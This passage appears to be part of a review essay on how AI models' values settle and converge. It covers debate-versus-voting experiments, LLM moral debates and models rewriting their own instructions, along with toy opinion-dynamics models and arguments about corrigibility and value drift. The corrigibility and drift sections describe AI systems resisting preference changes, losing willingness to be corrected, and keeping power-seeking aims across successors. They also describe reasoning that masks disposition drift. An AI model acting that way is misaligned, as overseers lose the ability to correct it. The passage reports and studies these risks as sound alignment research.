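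| | Pigs suffer | If pigs suffer, eating them is wrong | Eating pigs is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second author | Yes | No | No |
| Third author | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. It can arise only when at least three sentences are jointly inconsistent although any two of them are compatible. Averaging the judgments gives levels of support (two-thirds, two-thirds and one-third) that one consistent person could hold as probabilities. The contradiction appears only when someone turns each level into a yes or no.

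In *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* (2022), written when language models were much weaker, Betz and Richardson tested whether models combine opinions in this way. They simulated groups of authors who each held consistent beliefs about how to order some items, had them write texts in a very simple artificial language, and trained small models on the texts. A model's confidence in a sentence roughly matched the share of authors who believed it, and the models contradicted themselves about as often and as badly as the authors' combined votes did. Betz and Richardson thought this might partly explain why ordinary models at the time contradicted themselves. One such model placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw.

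Betz and Richardson then tried to reduce the model's contradictions with a method based on reflective equilibrium, which Betz had helped to formalise with Beisbart and Brun. The model wrote out what followed from a few sentences it leaned toward accepting, trained on what it had written, and repeated this many times. Its contradictions became much less common, and its beliefs eventually settled. Models that started out more coherent moved less from their original beliefs. The texts sometimes included sentences that the model rejected when it wrote them, which Betz and Richardson take as a sign that it was drawing inferences as well as repeating itself.

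In this small world, the models formed their beliefs by something like averaging and repaired them by something like reasoning. But the artificial language could express only an ordering, and Betz and Richardson left open whether the results apply to models trained on ordinary text. More recently, *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) developed a method for full-sized language models and connected reflective equilibrium with greater accuracy and truthfulness. That connection can be checked only on questions that have right answers. Beliefs can also become coherent around an idea that starts with no basis, like the latte stereotype in Seckin and colleagues' simulations.

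### Debating compared with voting

If arguing helps copies of a model, debating before a vote should give better answers than voting alone. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared the two on seven sets of questions, including arithmetic, medicine and formal logic. Five copies of a model answered each question, read one another's responses and answered again, for up to five rounds, before voting. For comparison, the copies also voted on their first answers.

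Voting alone was more accurate on average than debate for both small models tested. A single copy of Qwen2.5-7B got 72.1 per cent of answers right, the best form of debate got 73.8 per cent, and voting got 76.9 per cent. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0, 69.9 and 72.4 per cent. Debate did slightly better than voting on some subjects, such as medicine for Qwen. Tests with a larger Qwen model and with GPT-4 also found little or no advantage for debate. The questions closest to values asked which of two texts was more helpful or harmless. Both small models scored around 50 per cent on these whether they debated or voted, which is what guessing would achieve.

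Choi and colleagues explain the pattern with a theorem about a simplified debate. Each copy has some units of belief in each possible answer, and the chance that it gives an answer is that answer's share of its units. After each round it adds one unit to an answer for every copy that gave it, itself included. If p(t) is its belief in the right answer after round t, then

p(t+1) = (1 − w) × p(t) + w × (the share of copies that answered correctly),

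where w is the number of copies it reads divided by its new total of units.

Suppose five copies each start with three units on the right answer and two on a wrong one, so p is 0.6. On average, three of the five will answer correctly. Each copy adds one unit for each of the five answers, which gives it six units out of ten on the right answer, and p is still 0.6. If four copies happen to answer correctly, p rises to 0.7 for every copy, and if only two do, it falls to 0.5. The copies' beliefs move, but on average they get no closer to the truth. This makes p a martingale, a process whose expected next value is always its current value. A vote does better because it combines separate answers. If each copy has a 0.6 chance of being right, a majority of five is right about 68 per cent of the time.

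Under the formula, each copy averages its belief with a random sample of answers. In the example, the new answers get a weight of a half in the first round, a third in the second and a quarter in the third, as in Hegselmann and Krause's case of hardening positions, so chance matters most in the early rounds. The copies also count the same evidence repeatedly. If four of them happen to give the same answer, they all become more confident in it, even though the answers came from a belief they already shared.

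The theorem requires each copy's belief to equal the average belief of the copies it reads. This holds if all the copies start alike and read every answer, but it can fail if they start with different beliefs or read only some of the answers. It also holds for a copy that reads only its own earlier answers, which is the closest case to a person thinking alone. On this model, the person would become surer of something as she kept thinking, but on average would be no more likely to be right.

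A more important assumption is that a copy only counts answers. If one copy found a mistake in another's calculation, its answer would still add just one to the count. Because the theorem leaves out arguments, it can't show that they are useless. The experiments are better evidence, and they fit the theorem only roughly. Choi and colleagues describe the average accuracy of individual copies as essentially flat from the first round to the fifth. Qwen's accuracy in medicine did stay at 80 per cent, but in formal logic it fell from 49 to 40 per cent, apparently because debate led some copies to abandon correct answers.

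Debate became much more useful when the experimenters stopped any copy that reached the right answer from changing it. In formal logic, this raised Qwen's result after five rounds from 50 to 68 per cent. The rule pulls the discussion toward the truth, as the true value τ does in Hegselmann and Krause's later model. Applying it to a question about values would require first deciding which answer was right.

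### Several voices in one chain of reasoning

Arguments may have more effect when a single model writes them as it works toward an answer. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, compared DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason before answering, with DeepSeek-V3, a related model without that training. They gave both models 8,262 problems and had another AI model look for signs of conversation in the responses. After allowing for length, R1's reasoning was 34.5 percentage points more likely to include a question followed by an answer, and 21.3 points more likely to include a change of perspective. For example, when R1 was asked to rewrite a sentence about hatred, it proposed adding "deep-seated" and then objected that this wasn't in the original.

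The labelling model counted seven perspectives in that piece of reasoning. Kim and colleagues tested the model on transcripts of human debates without the speakers' names. It attributed 82 per cent of the words correctly when there were two speakers and 69 per cent when there were four, so it can tell real speakers apart fairly well. That accuracy doesn't establish that a text by one model has several speakers, since a single person can also write "wait, that can't be right".

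Another experiment suggests that the conversational style helps cause the better answers. In a smaller version of R1, Kim and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity associated with expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". When they strengthened it, the model's accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent on a task that involved reaching a target number by arithmetic, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. The model also checked its work more often, and the researchers attribute part of the improvement to this and similar habits.

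Kim and colleagues also trained a small model on the same puzzles, rewarding it only for correct answers in the right format. Its reasoning began to include questions to itself and conflicts between approaches, but reconciliation hardly became more common. Kim and colleagues suggest that the approaches were competing instead of working together. This makes sense for arithmetic, where an attempt either reaches 32 or doesn't, and averaging two failed attempts doesn't help. R1 reconciled conflicting views more often than V3, but the paper defines reconciliation as combining views into something coherent, which needn't involve a midpoint.

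A model thinking about values can't check its attempts against a target, so the result may depend more on whether its voices really hold different values. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) found in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* that the voices often don't. They used about 1,200 value profiles from World Values Survey respondents and told language models to play these people in discussions of topics such as the retirement age. From the start, more than half of the characters failed to express their assigned values. Only 2 to 7 per cent drifted after repeated conversations, so a model's characters may seem stable partly because they never took on the intended values.

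Where the distribution of values did shift, moderate profiles tended to become more traditional and more concerned with security than with self-expression, and some rare combinations of values became more common. This didn't look like averaging, which would have pulled the extreme profiles toward the middle.

### Deciding who was to blame

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate moral questions in pairs. They used 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, choosing those on which commenters disagreed most. The models debated whether to blame the writer, the other people, everyone or no one, and could also ask for more information. Because these are different models rather than copies of one, the debates are more like discussions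 between people than reflection by one mind.

In one format, both models gave a verdict at the same time. If they disagreed, they read each other's explanations and tried again, for up to four rounds.

| Pair | Agreed at once | How often each changed its first verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 66.1% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT and Gemini | 53.6% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

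GPT looked much less stubborn when the models took turns and it answered after Claude. They agreed in the first round nearly 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 66 per cent when neither saw the other's answer, so roughly two-thirds of their likely disagreements had disappeared. GPT could read Claude's reasons in both formats, and the difference was whether it had already committed to a verdict. The quality of Claude's arguments therefore probably doesn't explain most of these agreements.

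When GPT answered first, Claude agreed with it in the first round only 40 per cent of the time, less often than when neither could see the other's verdict. If Claude had given GPT's verdict any positive weight, agreement should have risen. The instructions for the two formats differed, which might also explain the drop. According to the statistical model that Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted to all the debates, Claude was hardly affected by verdicts it had just read.

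The instructions affected how willing the models were to change their verdicts. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told them to give more weight to reaching consensus, GPT changed its verdict five times as often when debating Claude and eighteen times as often when debating Gemini. Yet agreement between Claude and GPT rose only from 90.6 to 93.8 per cent. In some debates, the models swapped verdicts, like the two people in DeGroot's model who each adopt the other's opinion outright.

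The values in the models' explanations shifted too. Another AI model labelled each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48. When models first disagreed and later agreed, the overlap between the values they cited grew by 30 to 60 per cent, compared with 6 to 17 per cent when they never agreed. After changing their verdicts, Claude and Gemini often cited values that GPT had cited earlier, such as personal autonomy. GPT most often began citing empathy and understanding.

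A model would produce this pattern if it found an appeal to autonomy convincing, or if it changed its verdict for some other reason and then adopted the explanation that came with the new verdict. In either case, it added a consideration it hadn't mentioned before, which averaging two verdicts wouldn't involve.

### A model talking to itself or rewriting itself

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns. They turned each message into a list of numbers representing its content and style, and removed the differences due to topic. Conversations by different models began with similar numbers, then diverged to numbers typical of each model. This also happened when the copies had neutral roles instead of arguing for and against, and when the researchers repeated some of the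 conversations.

If two copies with the same role and nearly the same opening message simply averaged their positions, they would end roughly where they began. The exchange moved them, though the change may have been mostly in style. In a related case, according to Ko and Geiping, Anthropic reported in 2025 that more than 90 per cent of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 went from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. One proposed explanation is that copies amplify each other. If each reply is 10 per cent warmer than the last, ten replies make the conversation about 2.6 times as warm, far outside the range of the opening messages.

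In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that a model's performance levelled off when they repeatedly told it to correct its answers on moral grounds. They think the instructions activate moral concepts that make the model less uncertain. If so, the stability depends partly on someone repeating the instruction.

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) reports the closest experiment to an agent choosing its own values. Six models started with no written instructions and could write their own. Each model drafted instructions, tested them in conversations with a copy of itself that followed them, and then adopted them, rejected them or declared that it had finished. Each model had nine runs, for a total of 54. In some runs the model had no assigned goal, and in others it was asked to make itself happier or better.

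Two Claude models stopped on their own in all 18 of their runs, while GPT-4o did so in one of nine. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs of every model, usually from the first version. When Stroganov asked five of the models about their values without letting them rewrite anything, each model's answers matched its own final instructions better than they matched any other model's. So the models seem mostly to have written down values they already expressed.

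The wording still changed a good deal. In 22 of the 54 runs, a model dropped all mention of honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty after including it in an earlier version. One Claude run ended with only eight words: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." When Gemini 3 Pro tried to make itself happier, it went through a series of characters, criticising each in favour of the next. In one run, it replaced a Weaver with a Gardener because a tapestry is dead and doesn't grow, but later returned to both characters, giving a reason for each change.

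Stroganov measured the content of the instructions, not the models' behaviour under them, which may have changed much less. GPT-4o rewrote its instructions 101 times in one run. In a blind test of 20 of those revisions, GPT-4o couldn't reliably tell answers given before a revision from those given after it.

### Conformity, reasons and chance

A model that changes its verdict may be following the other debater, responding to a reason, or varying by chance, as it might have without the debate. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment once, so their results don't distinguish chance from the other two explanations. In Stroganov's study, none of the models' 631 notes on their attempts to improve themselves mentions that a difference between two versions might be due to chance.

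Researchers could separate the causes of a changed verdict by giving a model the same dilemma again under different conditions. In an invented example, the model changes its verdict 10 per cent of the time when it only answers again, 22 per cent when it also sees another model's verdict, 25 per cent when that verdict comes with a poor argument, and 37 per cent when it comes with a good one. Chance would account for about 10 points, and seeing the other verdict for another 12. The quality of the argument would account for the 12-point difference between the last two conditions.

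Chance and reasons are harder to separate when a model debates a copy of itself. The copy can only offer arguments that the model could have written, but these may include one that the model didn't write this time. Likewise, a woman thinking about animal pain might compare pigs with newborns on one evening and not on another. She would think of the comparison partly by luck, but it would still give her a reason to change her mind.

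A model's stated reasons for changing can be unreliable. Stroganov reports that Grok-4 once added the words "health literacy" to its instructions and called the result a genuine step forward. Written reasoning can also hide a change in a model's dispositions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes tests on models after further training on partly harmful material. When 75 per cent of the material was harmful and the models answered immediately, they gave the desired answers to questions about self-interest 21 percentage points less often than a comparison model. The gap was 5 points when they could first write a few sentences of reasoning.

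Part of the gap closed because reasoning pushed every model's score toward the maximum, which left less room for differences. But a researcher who saw only the reasoned answers would have missed most of the change. The same could happen in a debate. Copies might agree after writing out their arguments but still differ from one another, or from their earlier selves, when they have to answer immediately.

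## What the models imply about convergence toward human values

"Convergence" can mean that an agent's values become stable, that several agents come to share the same values, or that an agent's values get closer to human ones. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for another. For example, copies of a language model could reach the same view both when they argue in writing and when they answer immediately, even if most people would reject that view.

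### Settling, agreeing and getting closer

If an AI reflects on how much a pig's pain matters, on a scale from 0 to 1, and always answers 0.6 from then on, its value has settled. Another AI could settle at 0.3, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulated agents often settled on different values. *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel, 2023) reports a more encouraging result from simulations of another formal model, in which reflection increased agreement but did not produce a unique outcome. Freivogel concludes that more than one outcome can be justified.

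Agreement among AIs doesn't necessarily bring them closer to human values. Suppose people give a pig's pain a weight of 0.9. Ten AIs could all settle at 0.6, perhaps only because they had the same training. If two AIs start at 0.5 and 0.9 and meet at 0.7, they agree more than before, but the second has moved away from the human value.

An AI's values can also get closer to human values without settling. If people keep changing their minds, an AI that follows them closely will keep changing too.

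### How the modeller's choices decide the answer

In an invented example, an AI has three parts, which put the importance of a pig's pain at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. People put it at 0.9. (Real people disagree about pigs, so a single fixed number for human values makes the problem easier than it is.)

If the parts average only with one another, using equal weights, all three reach 0.6 in one round and stay there. With other weights they could reach a different value, but never one above 0.7, because an average can't exceed its largest input.

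If every part also averages in a fixed human value of 0.9, with the same weight as each part's opinion, all three parts move to 0.675 in the first round. They then close a quarter of the remaining gap each round and converge to 0.9. Any positive weight on the human value would eventually produce the same result, because it is the only opinion that never changes.

Under bounded confidence, the outcome depends on the threshold. At 0.15, the human value influences none of the parts, because even the nearest is 0.2 away, and the parts merge at 0.6. At 0.25, the human value influences the part at 0.7. The other two parts pull this one back to 0.675 in the first round, but it stays within the threshold distance of the human value and gradually draws the others up. By the fifth round, the human value influences all three parts directly, and they end at 0.9.

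With a threshold of 0.22, the human value at first influences the part at 0.7, which is the closest to it. But the AI's other parts pull that part down to 0.675, which is 0.225 from the human value and therefore beyond the threshold. The human value then has no further influence, and the AI ends at 0.625.

| What each part listens to | Where the AI ends |
|---|---|
| The other parts only | 0.6 |
| The other parts and the human value | 0.9 |
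| Anything within 0.15 | 0.6 |
| Anything within 0.22 | 0.625 |
| Anything within 0.25 | 0.9 |

The tipping point in the model is exactly 0.225, but nobody knows how to measure such a threshold in a real AI, or whether one exists. The choice of members matters just as much. If the parts average with everyone, including a second member whose opinion is fixed at 0.3, perhaps an owner who sells cheap pork, they end at 0.6, the same value they would have reached without any influence from people.

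So a modeller can get either answer from the same AI and the same human values, depending on whom they assume the AI listens to and how far those people's values can be from its own. Because these assumptions determine the answer, the example gives no reason to expect one over the other.

### Whether human values have a broad basin of attraction

People who hope that a nearly human agent would correct itself often appeal to a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which a process leads to the same end. In the bounded confidence model, an AI with no inner conflict reaches the human value if it starts within the threshold and otherwise never moves. The width of the basin is therefore the threshold, which the modeller assumes.

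The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued for a broad basin without assuming a threshold, but his argument concerns corrigibility rather than values in general. A corrigible AI lets its makers change its preferences. *Corrigibility and the Frontiers of AI Alignment* (2026) explains why researchers expected corrigibility to be unnatural. A rational agent judges a proposed change by its current preferences, and by those preferences a future in which it wants something else usually looks worse. Goldstein's paperclip maker, for example, would ordinarily refuse to start making staples.

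In an argument that Wei Dai quotes at length in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, Christiano says that an agent that builds another agent will generally want the new one to share its preferences. If the first agent's makers gave it a distorted version of their preferences, it will pass on the distortion, which copying errors may make worse. A corrigible agent instead wants the new agent to share its overseer's preferences. It may know those preferences only roughly, but it knows that the overseer would like the approximation to improve. Agents with many different initial errors would therefore move toward the same preferences, and their makers would only have to get close enough for the agents to be corrigible.

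Dai doubts that this is enough to make a corrigible AI safe. An overseer and a corrigible AI together form an agent, and its values may be a distorted version of what the overseer really values, assuming people can be wrong about their own values. The overseer may give too much weight to a current ideology, or may prefer advisers who never disagree. People may also be careless about new experiences AI makes possible, or about messages an AI has designed to persuade them. If an overseer puts a pig's pain at 0.4 but would put it at 0.9 after hearing the arguments, an AI that learns her present view perfectly will also put it at 0.4, and will get to 0.9 only if she does.

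Someone who thinks corrigibility leads to good values must therefore believe that human values have a broad basin, so that people and AI together can recover from a poor start. Christiano had offered the basin as an advantage of corrigibility over building AIs that try to learn human values directly and act on them, but Dai points out that such a basin would also help those AIs, and others built in different ways. Dai leaves open whether the basin exists, and asks how sure AI builders should be that it does before they go ahead.

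This objection seems right, though limited. Christiano's argument explains how an AI could correct its errors about what its overseer wants, but explains much less about how it could correct errors that the overseer shares. One commenter defends the argument by saying that a corrigible AI at least avoids locking in the wrong preferences, whereas an AI that learns values directly may act permanently on its best guess. One reply is that an overseer who dislikes counterarguments could lock in bad values through a corrigible AI, while researchers might be able to inspect what a value-learning AI had learned and notice the problem.

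Another commenter guesses that there is a broad basin for those who are careful, and describes it as very thin along some dimensions and very thick along others. The careful approach would be to build an AI that works out values roughly as people do and looks for mistakes in its own reasoning. It would have to rely on its current idea of a mistake, which might be wrong. The commenter thinks it could still remove errors faster than it added them, because broad principles of learning are easier to get right than particular questions about value. Dai replies that by a generous estimate only three people were working full time on the relevant questions, so humanity could hardly count on being careful enough.

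The idea that a basin can be thin in some directions improves on the opinion models, in which a single distance usually determines the outcome. An AI that reasons well might recover from badly wrong views about pigs, fish and promises. But a small fault in how an AI judges arguments could do more damage than all three of those errors together.

### When people change as well

In the earlier example, the human value stayed at 0.9 whatever the AI did. A comment on Dai's post considers what happens when people and an AI influence each other. The AI learns from people's corrections, but it also helps build the society in which the next generation grows up. The commenter thinks it would be astonishing if this process had only one stable outcome over several generations. Each step might seem reasonable to the people living at the time, and the process could still lead to an outcome that people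 today would find appalling.

Even simple averaging shows the problem. Suppose the AI starts at 0.6 and people at 0.9. If the AI gives people's opinion half the weight in each round, and people give the AI's opinion a tenth, they converge at 0.85. If the two weights are reversed, they converge at 0.65. The gap closes completely in both cases, so anyone who measured only the gap would record complete success, even though people did most of the moving in the second case.

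The commenter wants a way to tell when a future society would be wrong to approve of its own condition. The clearest case is a population with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains, who have no complaints. The commenter suggests breaking ties between possible futures by asking whether a change to people's minds has destroyed their ability to survive as hunter-gatherers. The people with electrodes would fail this test because they would do nothing to protect themselves from predators. But many people with cruel views could survive as hunter-gatherers, so the test could detect only the crudest kinds of damage.

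One commenter questions whether any of this affects what researchers should do. With or without a basin, they would want an AI whose values fall within the range that people actually hold, and a basin would only make their errors less serious. This is a fair point about the initial design, but whether a basin exists matters more afterwards, because people who believe in a broad basin have less reason to keep checking how the AI's values are changing.

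### A reason to defer

*Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* argues that an AI whose values are close enough to human ones would work out for itself that its values need correcting. The AI would reason that its knowledge and computing power are limited, so its choices may not be the best ones. It would also recognise that people built it for a purpose and, being fallible too, may have given it the wrong goals. It should then treat its present goals as provisional and try to find out what its makers should have intended.

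The post sets three requirements. First, the AI has to be willing to change its goals, and must understand that it can't use its current goals to decide whether to change them, because by that standard the answer will always be no. Second, it has to care about what people want. Third, its changes have to bring it closer to human values overall without destroying its willingness to keep changing. The post describes meeting the third requirement as a large research project, so the AI would also have to be quite capable.

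Most of the argument's steps concern facts about the AI, and a capable AI could accept them all without changing its goals. The weak step is the claim that a manufactured object takes its purpose from its maker, and that the AI's designers and the AI itself can infer from this what it ought to do. People know that natural selection shaped them to leave descendants, but many use contraception without thinking it a mistake. An AI could likewise know exactly what its makers had in mind and not care. The post acknowledges this problem by listing caring about what people want as a requirement and saying that the AI must already be roughly aligned in this respect.

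Convergence depends almost entirely on whether an AI treats its values as estimates of what people value, which is different from having values close to theirs. Imagine an AI that gives a pig's pain a weight of 0.85 and regards this as its own value. When people tell it they would say 0.9, it learns something about people but has no reason to change its figure. A second AI starts at 0.3 but treats its figure as an estimate of what people value. Each time it consults them, it closes half the gap, going to 0.6, 0.75, 0.825 and then 0.863. After four consultations, it is closer to the human figure than the first AI, which is still 0.05 away.

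The second AI is averaging, so a model with the right weights would describe it perfectly. But those weights come from its aim of finding out what people value and don't depend on distance. A bounded confidence model with a threshold of 0.25 would mispredict both AIs, moving the first to 0.9 and leaving the second at 0.3.

Researchers could test this by training some AI models to hold a view close to most people's and others to hold a distant one. They would teach half of each group to treat the view as a provisional estimate of what people want, then tell all the models that people disagree with them. If starting distance mattered most, the close models would adjust more completely, whether or not their views were provisional. If deference mattered most, the distant models with provisional views would end up closer to most people's view than the close models with settled ones. A model might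 say it had changed its view without acting differently, so the researchers would also have to check its behavior in tasks where nobody mentioned the correction.

### A morality that judges itself

An AI that defers to people has a standard outside itself, at least as long as people don't simply come to agree with the AI. An agent that reflects alone may have none. In *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* (2015), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that this lack of an outside standard is a weakness of reflective equilibrium and of several proposals for making AI safe. A person trying to make her morality consistent stops when she no longer wants to change it. Her morality then meets its own standards, but so would many others, including some she would have found horrible when she began. The process starts from her original values, but the definition of a finished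 morality doesn't refer to them.

Armstrong also thinks mistakes are likely to end the process too early. Someone who values both individual freedom and the preservation of human cultures must strike a difficult balance. If she ever drops one of these values, the difficulty disappears, and she has little reason to bring the value back. If each round of reflection carried even a 1 per cent chance of losing a particular value for good, that value would have only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 rounds.

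Averaging models almost entirely fail to represent this danger. If concern for cultures starts with a fifth of the influence on an average, it keeps that share after any number of rounds. The coherence models come closer because they allow an agent to give up a commitment altogether. The faithfulness score in Beisbart and colleagues' model also addresses part of Armstrong's complaint, but only to the extent that the modeller gives it weight.

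Armstrong says designers could remedy this by reducing the errors, specifying most of the right values in advance, keeping the result close to where it started, or learning to recognise and avoid bad end points. A commenter suggests also forbidding an agent from making its morality simpler when it resolves inconsistencies, and Armstrong recalls having proposed something similar. A third participant points out that this would rule out some improvements, since someone who applies different moral rules to people of different races would make his morality both simpler and better by dropping the distinction.

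In a comment, Kaj Sotala questions whether there should be an end point at all. No society has yet reached a final set of values, and if values are partly adaptations to circumstances, they will keep changing as circumstances do. Sotala suggests asking how we would want values to change instead of where we would want them to stop. This avoids Armstrong's problem of a morality that approves of itself once and for all, but an agent would still have to use its present values to tell a good process of change from a bad one.

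### Whether a group's equilibrium means more

One participant in the same discussion objects that Armstrong imagines a single agent reflecting alone. The participant points out that engineers who distrust a process run several copies of it, and that a person with a new moral idea can find out what everyone else thinks of it. The participant concludes that reflective equilibrium means much more when a group reaches it than when one agent does, provided the group is varied.

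Another participant replies that groups converge too, sometimes in bad ways. Human groups may do well because more people have considered more options, or because their discussions are productive, but nobody has shown that groups of AIs would share these advantages. AI groups may also lack whatever keeps human groups from agreeing too quickly. The first participant answers that if the worry is that an AI will lose values as it reflects, its makers could keep another version of it for comparison, which would already make a small group.

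How much this helps depends on whether the two versions make the same mistakes, as it did when people averaged their own guesses. If each version has a 63 per cent chance of losing a value over 100 rounds, the chance that at least one keeps it is 60 per cent if the losses are independent and 37 per cent if the versions always make the same mistakes. Copies of one model are probably closer to the second case, because they share training and habits of argument.

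A comparison also can't show which version is right. If one version still has different rules for different races and the other has dropped them, the one that dropped them is better, even though it lost something. The participant's condition about variation must therefore also require that members can give each other reasons and recognise a good one when it comes from a single dissenter. A group that only averages its members' views will pull the dissenter back toward the rest.

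### Drift from one AI to the next

Values can also change without reflection. Christiano mentions successors that fail to pass on their values correctly, and the commenter who believed in a thin and thick basin compares building each AI from the last one's best guess to a random walk. Suppose an AI starts at the human value of 0.9, and each successor lands 0.01 above or below its predecessor at random. After 100 generations, the typical distance from 0.9 is about 0.1. If each successor first moves a fifth of the way back to 0.9 before taking its random step, the typical distance stays below 0.02 for any number of generations.

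Errors that all go the same way are more serious. If each successor's value is 0.01 lower than the last, the 50th successor's is 0.4. There is some reason to expect such errors, because some aims, such as acquiring more computing power, are useful to an AI whatever else it wants. An AI designing a more capable successor may take care to preserve those aims and give little thought to pigs. Correction still works here, since closing a fifth of the gap to the human value each time keeps every successor within 0.05 of it.

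After enough generations, the AIs' values therefore depend on whether something keeps correcting them, and little on whether the first AI started near human values. But an AI can fail to pass on its willingness to accept correction, just as it can fail to pass on its concern for pigs. Losing that willingness is worse because the later AIs would have no reason to restore it.

Correction also works only on faults that someone can detect. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes the supposed basin as an abstract picture of ordinary engineering, in which people test a design, find its faults and fix them. A corrigible AI is valuable because it doesn't interfere with this work. The post argues that engineers will fix the problems they can see and then stall before the most important ones. For instance, if tests could detect only differences greater than 0.1, engineers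 would bring an AI from 0.6 to 0.8 and then find nothing more to fix. Large gaps would shrink and small ones would remain, which is almost the reverse of bounded confidence.

### Errors in both directions

Someone who forecasts an AI's values with an averaging model may be too confident that an AI that starts near human values will stay near them. Suppose every part of an AI gives a pig's pain a weight between 0.8 and 0.9, because it has learned that people approve of kindness to animals. The AI then encounters an argument that pain matters only when it disrupts a creature's plans for its life, decides that pigs have no such plans, and lowers the weight to 0.1. The argument is poor, since it would also excuse hurting infants, but the AI might not notice. A better argument could raise the weight above 0.9, and people would come to agree once they heard it. An averaging model can't predict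 either change, because any average of the AI's initial views lies between 0.8 and 0.9.

The same forecaster may be too pessimistic about an AI that starts far from people's views. A second AI values the relief of suffering as much as anyone does, but it puts a pig's pain at 0.1 because it believes that a pig's squeals are mere reflexes. Once it reads what biologists know about pigs, it has no reason to keep the low figure and may go straight to 0.9. Under bounded confidence with a threshold of 0.25, it would ignore people forever because their views are too far from its own.

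A third AI might also start at 0.1, but because it doesn't care about suffering. Reading the same research would not change its opinion. A model that takes only opinions as inputs can't distinguish the two AIs that start at 0.1. To distinguish them, researchers would have to change the belief about reflexes and see whether the value changed too.

Even after a value has changed, it can be hard to tell what it depended on. In the discussion of Armstrong's post, one participant notes that Westerners have largely stopped honouring their ancestors, and thinks they stopped because it was expensive and the ancestors didn't insist on it. Another says they stopped because they no longer believe their ancestors exist. A third replies that, according to surveys, many Westerners believe they do. If the second participant is right, people's values may hardly have changed, and the practice could return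 if the belief did. If the first is right, people gave up something they valued because it was inconvenient, and an AI could likewise give up any human value that was inconvenient to keep.
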